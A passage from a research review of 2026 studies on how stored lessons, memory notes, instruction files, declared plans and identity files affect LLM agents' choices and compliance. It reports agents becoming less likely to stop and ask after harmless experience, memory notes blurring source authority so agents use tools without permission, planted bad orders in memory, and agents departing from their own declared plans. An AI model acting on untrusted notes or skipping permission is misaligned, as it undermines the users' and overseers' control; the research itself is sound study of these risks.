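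The results also may not apply to a standing policy such as "ask before deleting files". The lessons in these experiments are mostly advice on how to succeed at a task. The model is already trying to succeed, and it may know the advice or be able to work it out. A rule about asking permission or using pnpm specifies which of several workable actions to take. A model might therefore gain little from a lesson about checking search results but still follow a rule about pnpm every time.

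Zhao and colleagues can't settle this with their design, because their nine environments test whether an agent reaches a goal, not whether it follows a rule along the way. In a separate study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, members of the same group (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) report that experience from entirely harmless tasks can make an agent behave less safely in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the stored experience being mostly about completing tasks. Such an agent could complete at least as many ordinary tasks as before while becoming less likely to stop and ask.

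## When does a single written note change the next choice?

The success rate on a long task is a poor measure of one lesson's influence, because an agent may take dozens of steps between reading the lesson and finishing the task. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) instead tested a single choice, in which a model read one note and named the tool it would use next.

### A lesson from bad luck

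Nakayashiki created 256 imaginary situations, each involving a routine job such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Two tools could do the job at the same cost, and a log listed how often each had worked in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, so one more success or failure couldn't change which tool was better.

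In each situation, an agent had already done the job once. The experimenter scripted that run, including which tool the agent used and whether it worked or returned a temporary error such as "ERROR 503: upstream temporarily unavailable", so a failure didn't indicate that the agent had chosen badly. A model then wrote a lesson from the record of that run, using slightly modified ReasoningBank instructions. Finally, a new session of the same model read the log, the result of the earlier run and one note, and named the tool it would call first.

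Only the note changed. It was either the lesson from that run, a lesson the same model had written when the same tool had the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the job, or an order to always use the worse tool. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers, and the design and planned analysis were public before the experiment began. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Earlier run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note | Order to use the worse tool |
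|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. Models that read an irrelevant note did so in 0.4%, so the content effect was 11.2 points. Taking these rates at face value, the lesson changed the choice in at least about 97% (11.2/11.6) of the runs in which models read it and chose the worse tool.

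An irrelevant fact is a fairly weak comparison, because a lesson could contain up to three pieces of advice and might influence a model just by looking like advice. But the rate was also 0.4% with a lesson that the same model had written after a success, and that lesson looked like advice too.

News of a failure might also make a model switch tools whatever note it reads. With the irrelevant note, the rate rose only from 0.1% after a success to 0.4% after a failure. The study's main measure subtracts this rise from the rise among models that read the lesson:

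$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

But the lesson wasn't enough by itself. When a model read the same lesson but learned that the earlier run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. Lucky successes had no comparable effect either. After the worse tool had worked by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note, probably because they could see from the log that it usually did worse.

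### Why the readers switched tools

The lesson gave its reader no new information about the tools. A lesson from a random error can guide the next choice even if it records nothing useful.

In one of Nakayashiki's examples, Qwen 3.8 Max used the better of two backup tools, received an error, and wrote a lesson recommending that an agent "immediately try the alternate backup tool in the same run". This is sensible advice in the middle of a failed run, but in the next session the model applied it at the start of a new run. It chose the worse tool, explaining that the better one had just failed and that the stored guidance was to fall back. With the irrelevant note, the same model chose the better tool and pointed out that it had worked in 309 of 365 runs, compared with 196 of 365 for the other.

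Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4 made the same kind of mistake in two other printed examples. All three examples come from cases where the reader chose badly, so they can't show how common the mistake was. In its lesson after a failure, Claude Opus 5.5 instead described the failure as "expected variance" and recommended the tool with the better record.

ReasoningBank's instructions may encourage bad lessons. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to think about why the run failed and to prefer "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". That makes sense if the agent could have fixed what went wrong, but here there was nothing to fix.

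A simpler explanation is that the model switched because it read about the failure a second time in the lesson. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no note that mentioned the failure again without giving advice. Nakayashiki suggests testing such a note next.

The effect also depended on whether the log included a sentence stating that failures were independent, one-off events, as it did in half of the situations. The lesson raised the rate of worse-tool choices by 4.2 points in those situations and by 18.1 points in the others, using the same measure as above. Without the sentence, an agent might reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, so switching wasn't clearly a mistake. But models with the irrelevant note had the same grounds for suspicion and almost never switched. When the sentence was present, switching was a mistake, and the lesson still caused some of it.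 The models that wrote the lessons had also seen the sentence, so it may have improved the lessons, the way later sessions read them, or both.

### Eleven models and two changes to the instructions

Individual models varied widely around the 11.6% average. Nakayashiki also had the models write lessons under two other sets of instructions. One added a reminder to ReasoningBank's instructions to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, because a single outcome isn't evidence that the decision was right or wrong. The other gave the model the same instructions after a success as after a failure, including an instruction to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

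| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with reminder | Lesson, same instructions for both results | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 41.4% |
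| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–0.4% |

The order told the model to use the worse tool on every run and gave no reason. Four models followed it often, and the others hardly ever did. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 attempts across all four kinds of earlier run, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times. But lessons from a chance failure led both models to the worse tool in more than a tenth of cases. A developer who tested these models only by planting bad orders in their memory would have concluded that they were safe from bad notes. The lessons may have had more effect because they came with a plausible reason, though the experiment didn't test this.

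A lesson didn't have to name the worse tool to have this effect. None of Grok's failure lessons named it, but there were only two tools, so advice to switch could only mean using the other one. Of Claude Opus 5.5's failure lessons, 67% named the worse tool, and the model never chose that tool after reading them.

Each model read only its own lessons. The three models that never went wrong may have written better lessons or been better at ignoring bad ones. Giving each model the others' lessons would distinguish between these explanations.

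Averaged across the models, the reminder lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%, and using the same instructions for successes and failures lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change worked in every case, and neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. The second change also allowed the model to recommend no change, so its benefit could come from that or from treating successes and failures alike. Every failure in the experiment was meaningless, but in real use a tool may actually break, and a model that has learned to ignore failures might keep using it.

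### Reasons, record numbers and both together

*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests how the wording of a stored directive affects whether a model follows it. The model played an agent at a software company and inherited six one-line notes from earlier sessions. Before deciding what to do, it could check the original record behind one note. Without further guidance, six models used 88% of their checks on a note that supported the plan they were already following.

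The experimenter then added a line to the stored notes asking the agent to check a different record, memory_73. That record's one-line summary made a targeted discount sound like a success, but the record itself reported that customers had left and prohibited using the discount again. One version of the added line gave only the record's number. Another, of exactly the same length, described "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take", which identified the record and gave a reason to check it. A longer version included both the description and the number.

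The table shows how often some of the models checked the right record, in 20 or 40 runs per version.

| Model | No directive | Number only | Reason only | Reason and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5% | 15% | 100% | 2.5% |
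| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 0% |

In the first six models tested, the number alone led to the right record in 56% of runs, and the reason alone did in 91%. The difference was much smaller in nine other models, at 7.2 points (interval 0 to 14.4). So a reason can be far more effective than a number, but not for every model.

Three Claude models followed the reason much less often when the correct record number came after it. Nakayashiki tested this by changing a few characters at a time. Claude Opus 5 checked the right record, record 73, in all 40 runs with the reason alone, and also when "(as stated)" followed it. With "(memory_73)" it did so in 3 runs. With "(memory_44)", the number of a different record, it checked neither record 73 nor record 44. With the same ending, GPT-5.6 Sol checked record 44 every time. A new set of 80 runs per version on Opus 5 gave much the same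 pattern.

Opus 5 had therefore read the line closely enough to respond to tiny differences in it, even when it didn't do what the line asked. When the directive ended with "(set by the operator; follow it)", Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 checked the right record in all 25 runs, and Fable 5 in 22. When they could check two records, the three models also checked it in nearly every run, but always second. They may have put the directive behind their own first choice, but no version had two checks and no directive, so they might have checked that record second anyway.

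Rewording the reason could matter as much as adding a number, even when a person would probably read both wordings as the same instruction. When the reason referred to a direction "that is not currently in your plan", Opus 5 followed it in 7 of 40 runs and Fable 5 followed it in all of them. When the wording was "you are not planning to take at present", Opus 5 followed it every time and Fable 5 only five times.

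Nakayashiki repeated the test in 72 situations that other models had written, since an odd response to one invented company wouldn't tell us much. Adding the number to the reason reduced correct checks by 41 points for Opus 5 and 82 points for Fable 5.1. It increased them by 75 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and didn't change the rate for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of these differences carried over into the models' decisions. In one test, the original record showed that an old warning about the discount no longer applied. Opus 5's decision matched the record in every run with the reason and in none without a directive. But the reason made Fable 5.1's decision less likely to match the record, by 32 points. Getting a model to follow a note doesn't guarantee a better choice.

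The scenario may make notes more influential than usual. It comes from an earlier study by the same author, *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), whose system prompt calls the inherited memory "generally reliable" and tells the agent to reason from it.

These studies are also preprints by one person. In another part of the wording study, changing a single character that showed which plan was active moved the agent's check by 78 points. The first analysis reported a shift of only 7 points because it mixed up two labels. Nakayashiki disclosed the mistake and reran the test, which gave 82 points. Language models did most of the design, programming and drafting for *Lessons from Luck* and also reviewed the results. No outside human has reviewed it. Publishing the plan and data makes errors easier to find, but other researchers still need to repeat the work.

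### Does it matter who wrote the note?

A model might trust a note more if it believes it wrote the note. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this, using answers to quiz questions, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. Then they asked it again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". They usually also gave it advice that supposedly came from another model.

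Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its own first answer, but in only 13.1% when it could. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the first answer no longer made a significant difference when the researchers told Gemma that it came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

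Gemma might have been copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. To check, Kumaran and colleagues gave it a task it always got right, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its original answer in 8.8%, so its choice still depended on the question. Three larger or newer models also held to their visible answers in the latitude test. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a similar preference in ratings, where models judge actions they have just taken more favourably than the same actions by others.

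It isn't clear how far this applies to stored notes. Gemma's answer appeared as its own reply in the same conversation, whereas a new session usually receives a note as part of a file. An answer to a question about latitude is also not a rule for later choices. In *Lessons from Luck*, the models learned only that the lessons and the order to use the worse tool came from earlier runs of the task, so a label naming the author can't explain why Kimi K3 responded to one and not the other. None of these studies changes a lesson's named author while keeping its wording the same.

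For stored directives, there is more evidence that a claim of authority matters. Besides the line about the operator, a label on the directive made some difference to Opus 5. It checked the right record in 13 of 40 runs when the label was "set today" and in none when it was "inherited". The line about the operator also contained a direct command, so authority may not fully explain that line's effect.

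When an agent turns its history into notes, it can lose information about how much authority each source had. A remark in a web page and an instruction from the user may end up as similar sentences in memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tested seven ways of writing notes with seven models and reports that this loss can lead agents to use tools without permission. Labeling each note with an estimate of its source's authority reduced the problem considerably, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

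### How these results fit with agents that ignore their lessons

Zhao and colleagues replaced ReasoningBank's lessons with nonsense and found almost no change in success rates. Nakayashiki used nearly the same instructions to write lessons and found that the lessons' content could change what a model chose. These findings may be compatible because one study measured success and the other measured choices. This is an interpretation, since no study has tested both kinds of task together.

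A large change in behaviour can change the success rate only slightly. At the midpoints of the ranges in *Lessons from Luck*, the better tool works in about 86% of runs and the worse one in 60%. Choosing the worse tool in an extra 11% of runs would lower the success rate by only about 3 percentage points. The tests with nonsense lessons were too small to detect a difference that small.

A long task also gives an agent more chances to recover from a mistake. If a lesson leads it to open the wrong page, it can go back, and the record of what it has just seen may soon influence its choices more than the lesson does. Nakayashiki's experiment took the model's first answer as the result, so the model had no later steps in which to correct a lesson's influence.

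Many lessons also agree with what the agent would do anyway. Lessons written after the better tool had succeeded had almost no measurable effect, because models already chose that tool more than 99% of the time. Lessons from chance failures had a measurable effect because some of them advised against the default choice. The general advice that Zhao and colleagues tested may mostly resemble the lessons from successes.

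The evidence is mixed on whether specific orders influence models and vague advice doesn't. Kimi K3 ignored an explicit order but acted on more general lessons, and Opus 5 ignored an exact record number but followed a description. A note may need to be relevant to the model's current situation. The failure lessons changed choices only when the model had also just read about a failure, whereas the lessons retrieved during a long task often have little to do with the current step.

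*Remembered as Brief* (2026), a later study, shows that even a simple test of notes can overstate their effect. A user made a passing remark about anxiety during an unrelated chat, and five models wrote their own notes about the user. Most of the notes turned the remark into a lasting trait. The study then measured how often the models left important information out of a later answer. Gemini left it out 14 points more often with these notes than with no earlier chat. But compared with notes from the same chat without the remark, the difference was only 3 points and could have been chance. Most of the effect therefore came from having an earlier chat and notes about it, rather than from the remark. Of the five models, only DeepSeek showed a clear effect of the remark itself, at 8 points.

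Differences between the models may also explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues tested older models than Nakayashiki did, with none in common. Three of Nakayashiki's 11 models never followed a misleading lesson. A direct test would give the same models the same lessons in both a single choice and a long task, and record which tool they chose first and whether they finished.

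## Do agents follow instruction files and the plans they declare?

A coding agent works through many steps with its instruction file in the input throughout, unlike the models in the single-note tests. Several studies from 2026 recorded what agents did in such runs, some with rules written by people and others with the agents' own plans.

### Files that changed the work but not the result

Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents real problems from public Python projects and ran automatic tests on each solution. Their 138 new tasks come from projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent tried these tasks with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command. They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older set from popular projects. Those projects had no developers' file, so the agents tried the tasks only with no file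 and with a generated one. The table shows how many of the new tasks the agents solved.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Average success was 2.4 points higher with the developers' files than with no file, and about 2 points lower with the generated files. Both differences could easily be due to chance, as could the half-point drop on the older tasks. Success was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038).

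The agents hadn't ignored the files, though. With either kind of instruction file, they ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files. These extra steps raised the cost of running the models by about 20%. GPT-5.2 also wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning.

Agents used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. However, the researchers didn't randomize which files mentioned uv. A project whose file mentions uv probably uses it, and an agent could have learned that from the rest of the project.

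Comparing runs with and without a file avoids this problem, because the project stays the same. Agents used uv and the project-specific tools more when they had a file, so the file as a whole affected their tool use. Isolating the effect of the line about uv would require deleting only that line.

Gloaguen and colleagues similarly used a model to remove all advice on one topic at a time from the generated files, then ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the advice on testing, the average cost fell from $0.47 to $0.37 for a new task and from $0.33 to $0.28 for an older one. Success fell by 1.5 points on the new tasks and rose by 3.4 on the older ones, but both changes could be due to chance. The agent had probably been spending the extra money on tests that the file told it to run. A shorter file is also cheaper to process, but the researchers found no clear relationship between a file's length and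 the cost of a run.

Success didn't improve partly because the generated files mostly repeated what the agents could find elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. Many files contain overviews of the code, but these didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 Mini even took longer with a file, because it searched for the file and reread it, sometimes several times, although the text was already in its input.

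### Missing skill or missing knowledge

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested the same question with newer models and found no clear effect on success either. He ran Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 of them. The agents had either no file, the project's file in their input throughout, or a set of reference pages they could open as needed. Running each agent three times per task in each setup gave 288 usable results.

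Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it. Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri puts the largest plausible effect at under 10 percentage points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex. These limits are somewhat uncertain, because in his simulation a study of this size detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The agents also solved most tasks either every time or never, whatever they had read, which left few tasks where a file could have made a difference.

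Khatri attributes the result more to the agents' lack of skill than to a lack of knowledge. He looked closely at runs that had failed only a few of the tests. In one, the solution had to renew a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the right optimization but introduced a bug. A page of project conventions wouldn't have prevented either mistake. Khatri then reran two of these near misses with both agents, and the project's instruction file never turned a failure into a pass. However, he reran only two tasks and didn't test a file written to supply exactly what the agent had missed.

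One of the three files warned that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. When the same text was on a page it could choose to open, the average was 1.67. The average run took 45 minutes without the file and 34 with it, and success didn't change. This may be chance, because the counts come from only four tasks, one of which went the other way, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment. But it fits well with the earlier study, where files that often recommended testing led to more testing. If an agent merely worked harder whenever it had a file, the file that warned about slow tests should have led to more testing too.

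A written text can therefore change an agent's conduct a great deal without changing its success rate. We would expect this for many rules, because the tests only check whether the code works. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, about half of the statements in a typical project's files are rules. Writing tests and checking the work before declaring it done are among the most common subjects. Other rules cover the format of the messages that describe each change. An agent can fix a bug without following any of these rules.

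### How often agents comply

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked individual rules from 621 versions of instruction files against 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 real projects. For each rule that left a trace in the code, they used a model to write a small checking program, then ran it on the changes. Overall, agents complied more often than not, but they followed some rules consistently and others practically never.

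Nobody removed the rules in this study, so a rule that agents always followed may only describe what they would have done anyway. The rules that agents never followed are easier to interpret, because they can't have caused agents to comply.

When an agent follows a bad rule, that is better evidence that the rule influenced it than when it follows a sensible one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices, unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. An agent that relied only on its habits and the current state of the project would have had little reason to follow the outdated file.

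Rules are much less likely to work if the harness doesn't load them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tests whether agents follow open-source projects' rules about AI, such as a duty to disclose its use. Some projects put these rules in a file that the harness loads automatically, and others put them elsewhere. Without a reminder, agents opened the separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, according to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*.

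### Plans that someone else wrote

An agent also has to keep to its instructions as a run gets longer. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding harness whose standing instructions include a plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. They ran four models under eight versions of this plan, mainly on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software bugs.

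They scored each run by combining three fractions:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

$PPC$ is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. $POC$ is the share that first appear in the right order, and $PPF$ falls below 1 if the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. One agent began writing tests before it had looked at the code, then did the rest in order. Its fractions were 1, 3/4 and 1, so it scored 0.91. Another skipped both testing phases, so its fractions were 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and it scored 0.63. The score uses only the first appearance of each phase, so it measures whether a run followed the plan's outline but reflects little of how well the agent did each phase.

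Without any plan, all four models solved fewer tasks. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they went through most of the standard phases anyway. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from reading the code to patching it, and their drop was much larger, especially for R1. Yet when the DeepSeek models had the plan, they followed it less closely than the other two did. Similarly, agents often disobeyed the invented rule about pnpm, yet removing it had a large effect.

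High compliance can likewise be mostly habit. Devstral-small followed the standard plan's order almost perfectly. When the researchers changed the plan to put the patch before the test that reproduces the bug, Devstral-small usually still wrote the test first. In the runs where it solved the task, its average order score under the new plan was 0.75, exactly what an agent would get by using the old order every time. DeepSeek-V3 often patched first under the new plan, but it also tended to do so with no plan, so its behaviour isn't good evidence of obedience either.

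Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan, one that leaves out a phase, does more harm than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini usually write a reproducing test when they have no plan. When the plan omitted that test, they still often wrote one, but less consistently, and their success fell notably. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, while DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse.

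DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this conclusion. Under the plan without a reproducing test, it wrote its tool commands in the wrong format in 349 cases, and the runs ended in repeated errors. It failed in the same way in 413 cases when the researchers only added a request to summarise the changes at the end. That request can't have misled the model about how to fix the bug, so something about the altered instructions seems to have disrupted it, regardless of how good the plan was.

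Even the standard plan sometimes hurt performance. GPT-5 mini failed 34 tasks with the plan that it solved without it, though only 4 of these remained once the researchers allowed for chance variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty test of the bug, then kept changing its patch without getting the test to pass. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

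Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for every model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as the input fills with error messages and code. Consistent with this, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the agent became less likely to follow instructions as it wrote more functions. However, the reminders clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The other three models succeeded more often but did not follow the plan noticeably more closely. The reminders may have helped by refocusing the agent on its task. Repeating the task description instead of the plan would test this.

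Comparing successful and failed runs doesn't show whether following the plan helps, so the experiments that changed the plan are better evidence. GPT-5 mini skipped phases on easy tasks and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which gave its failed runs slightly higher compliance than its successful ones.

### Plans that the agent wrote

In SWE-agent, the harness's developers wrote the plan, but in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked models to write their own. Each model first chose one of four planning modes: predefined, where the plan is fixed in advance; sequential, where it changes after each step; hierarchical, where it divides the task into smaller goals; or search, where it lists several alternatives. The model then wrote a plan in that mode. An ordinary agent loop received the plan as text, and nothing enforced it.

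A program compared the plan with the agent's actions. It ignored parts of the plan that didn't describe an action and looked for a match for each remaining step. It counted the plan as kept only if every step had a match in the declared order, but the agent could take other actions in between. For example, one plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink, and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, and the program still counted the plan as kept.

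The table shows how often the agents kept to their plans. It also shows how often they completed the task with no plan, with the plan as text, and with software enforcing the mode the model had declared. Mind2Web is a set of tasks on real websites, and the other three sets appeared above.

| Tasks | Model | Kept to plan given as text | Success, no plan | Success, plan as text | Success, enforced mode |
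|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| | Gemma 4 | 21.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| | Gemma 4 | 28.2% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
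| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| | Gemma 4 | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2% | 33.2% | 33.8% | 40.4% |
| | Gemma 4 | 61.4% | 31.8% | 30.4% | 43.2% |

Agents followed between 12.1% and 67.9% of their plans. The range in the paper's abstract, 22% to 45%, excludes WebArena and Gemma's result on software. The WebArena figures are less certain than the rest because the paper's text gives higher numbers than its table.

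The models followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, they followed between 36.5% and 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8% to 21.4% of plans with six or seven. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts a plan as followed only if the agent carries out every step. If an agent carried out each step independently with probability $q$, it would follow a plan of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.9$, that is 59% for five steps and 35% for ten.

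On Mind2Web, Gemma followed 24.8% of plans with four or five steps. If each step were equally likely to fail, it would have followed about 13% of plans with six or seven steps, and it followed 13.4%. The scoring alone could therefore explain the drop. On household tasks, the same calculation predicts that Gemma would follow 36% of six- and seven-step plans, but it followed 4.8%. Gemma must have missed a larger share of the steps in longer plans on these tasks, perhaps because the tasks were also harder.

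The percentages in the table are also approximate, because people often disagree about whether an agent kept to a plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program's scores matched each person's judgments about as weakly.

### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues then built a separate program for each planning mode. The program for predefined plans takes the agent through a fixed list of steps, and the one for hierarchical plans hands each smaller goal to a worker. Once the model declares a mode, the harness runs the matching program, and the model can't drift back to acting one step at a time. The software guarantees that these runs keep the declared structure, so the researchers didn't measure whether they did. Agents could still run out of moves before finishing. With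 predefined plans on household tasks, they completed every step in only 54% to 73% of cases.

Giving the agent its plan as text changed success by at most 4.4 points in either direction. Enforcing the declared mode led to higher success than giving the plan as text in 10 of the 12 rows, often by a lot. The abstract reports an even larger gain on household tasks, from 48% to 92%, but the 92% comes from running DeepSeek-V4 in search mode on every task, which makes several complete attempts and picks the one that looks best. When the model chose its own mode, success was 72.1%, and some of that gain may also come from extra attempts.

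The predefined mode is a cleaner comparison because it allows only one attempt. When the researchers used it for every household task, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 55.6% of cases, Qwen3.6 in 55.0% and Gemma in 51.5%. These rates are about 8, 1 and 36 percentage points higher than with plans given as text. Gemma did so badly in the ordinary loop, with or without a plan, that its gain may come more from a better harness than from following a plan.

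Enforcement also increases compliance with rules that other people wrote. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were in the prompt. The improvement is direct evidence about conduct but, as with the hook that blocks npm, compliance produced by outside checks isn't evidence that the text guided the model.

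### Other people's rules and the agent's own plans

In these studies, agents used the tools that instruction files named but abandoned most of the plans they had written themselves. This doesn't establish that agents obey other people's rules better than their own plans, because the rules and plans differed in too many ways besides who wrote them.

An agent can satisfy an instruction about uv with one command at any point in a run, whereas a six-step plan fails if the agent misses one step. A developer who writes an instruction file also knows the project, while a model planning a household task has to guess where the mug is and should abandon the plan if the guess is wrong. A declared plan covers only one task, so an agent might treat it differently from a standing policy. The studies also used different models and harnesses. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for a partly followed plan,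 while Oota and colleagues gave none, so their figures for the same set of software tasks aren't comparable.

Gloaguen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the instructions. They gave GPT-5.1 Mini and the Qwen model instruction files generated by stronger models instead of their own. With the stronger models' files, success was 2% higher on the older tasks and 3% lower on the new ones, so the agents' own files had no consistent advantage. But this comparison didn't measure whether the agents followed the files.

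A better test would give the model the same plan in every run, but tell it in half of the runs that it wrote the plan and in the other half that the user did. Kumaran and colleagues varied the stated author of quiz answers in this way, but none of these studies did so for files or plans.

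## Do identity files shape an agent's conduct?

An identity file is usually much vaguer than a rule about uv or a six-step plan. A line such as "I'm careful with other people's data" doesn't name a command that a researcher could look for in a transcript. Studies have found that models' questionnaire answers about themselves are a poor guide to what they do, but in most of those studies the models hadn't read their own descriptions before they acted. Several experiments from 2026 gave agents descriptions of themselves and then edited, removed or swapped them.

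### Restoring an old description

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether undoing an edit to an agent's self-description also undoes the edit's effect. GPT-4.1 mini answered five questions about risky decisions at work, such as whether to release a barely tested fix. Its original self-description was "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware". The edited version was "concise, decisive, and action-oriented" and called for as few caveats as possible. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several scales, including a trait score for how closely the answer matched the edited style.

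In two of the four conditions, the agent also had memories. To create them, Tallam sent the agent messages from a user who wanted quick answers while the edited description was in place, and let the agent decide what to store. In the last condition, the agent got its original description back but kept the memories.

| Description | Memories | Trait score | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
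|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Present | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Present | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Editing the description was enough to move the trait score from 2.0 to 7.0, the top of the scale. Restoring the original brought it down only to 5.4. Tallam divides the shift that remained by the whole shift:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = \frac{3.4}{5.0} = 0.68$$

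A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the description returned the agent to its starting point, and 1 would mean that it made no difference. So about two-thirds of the change remained. The same calculation gives 0.94 for thoroughness, so the figure depends heavily on which scale is used.

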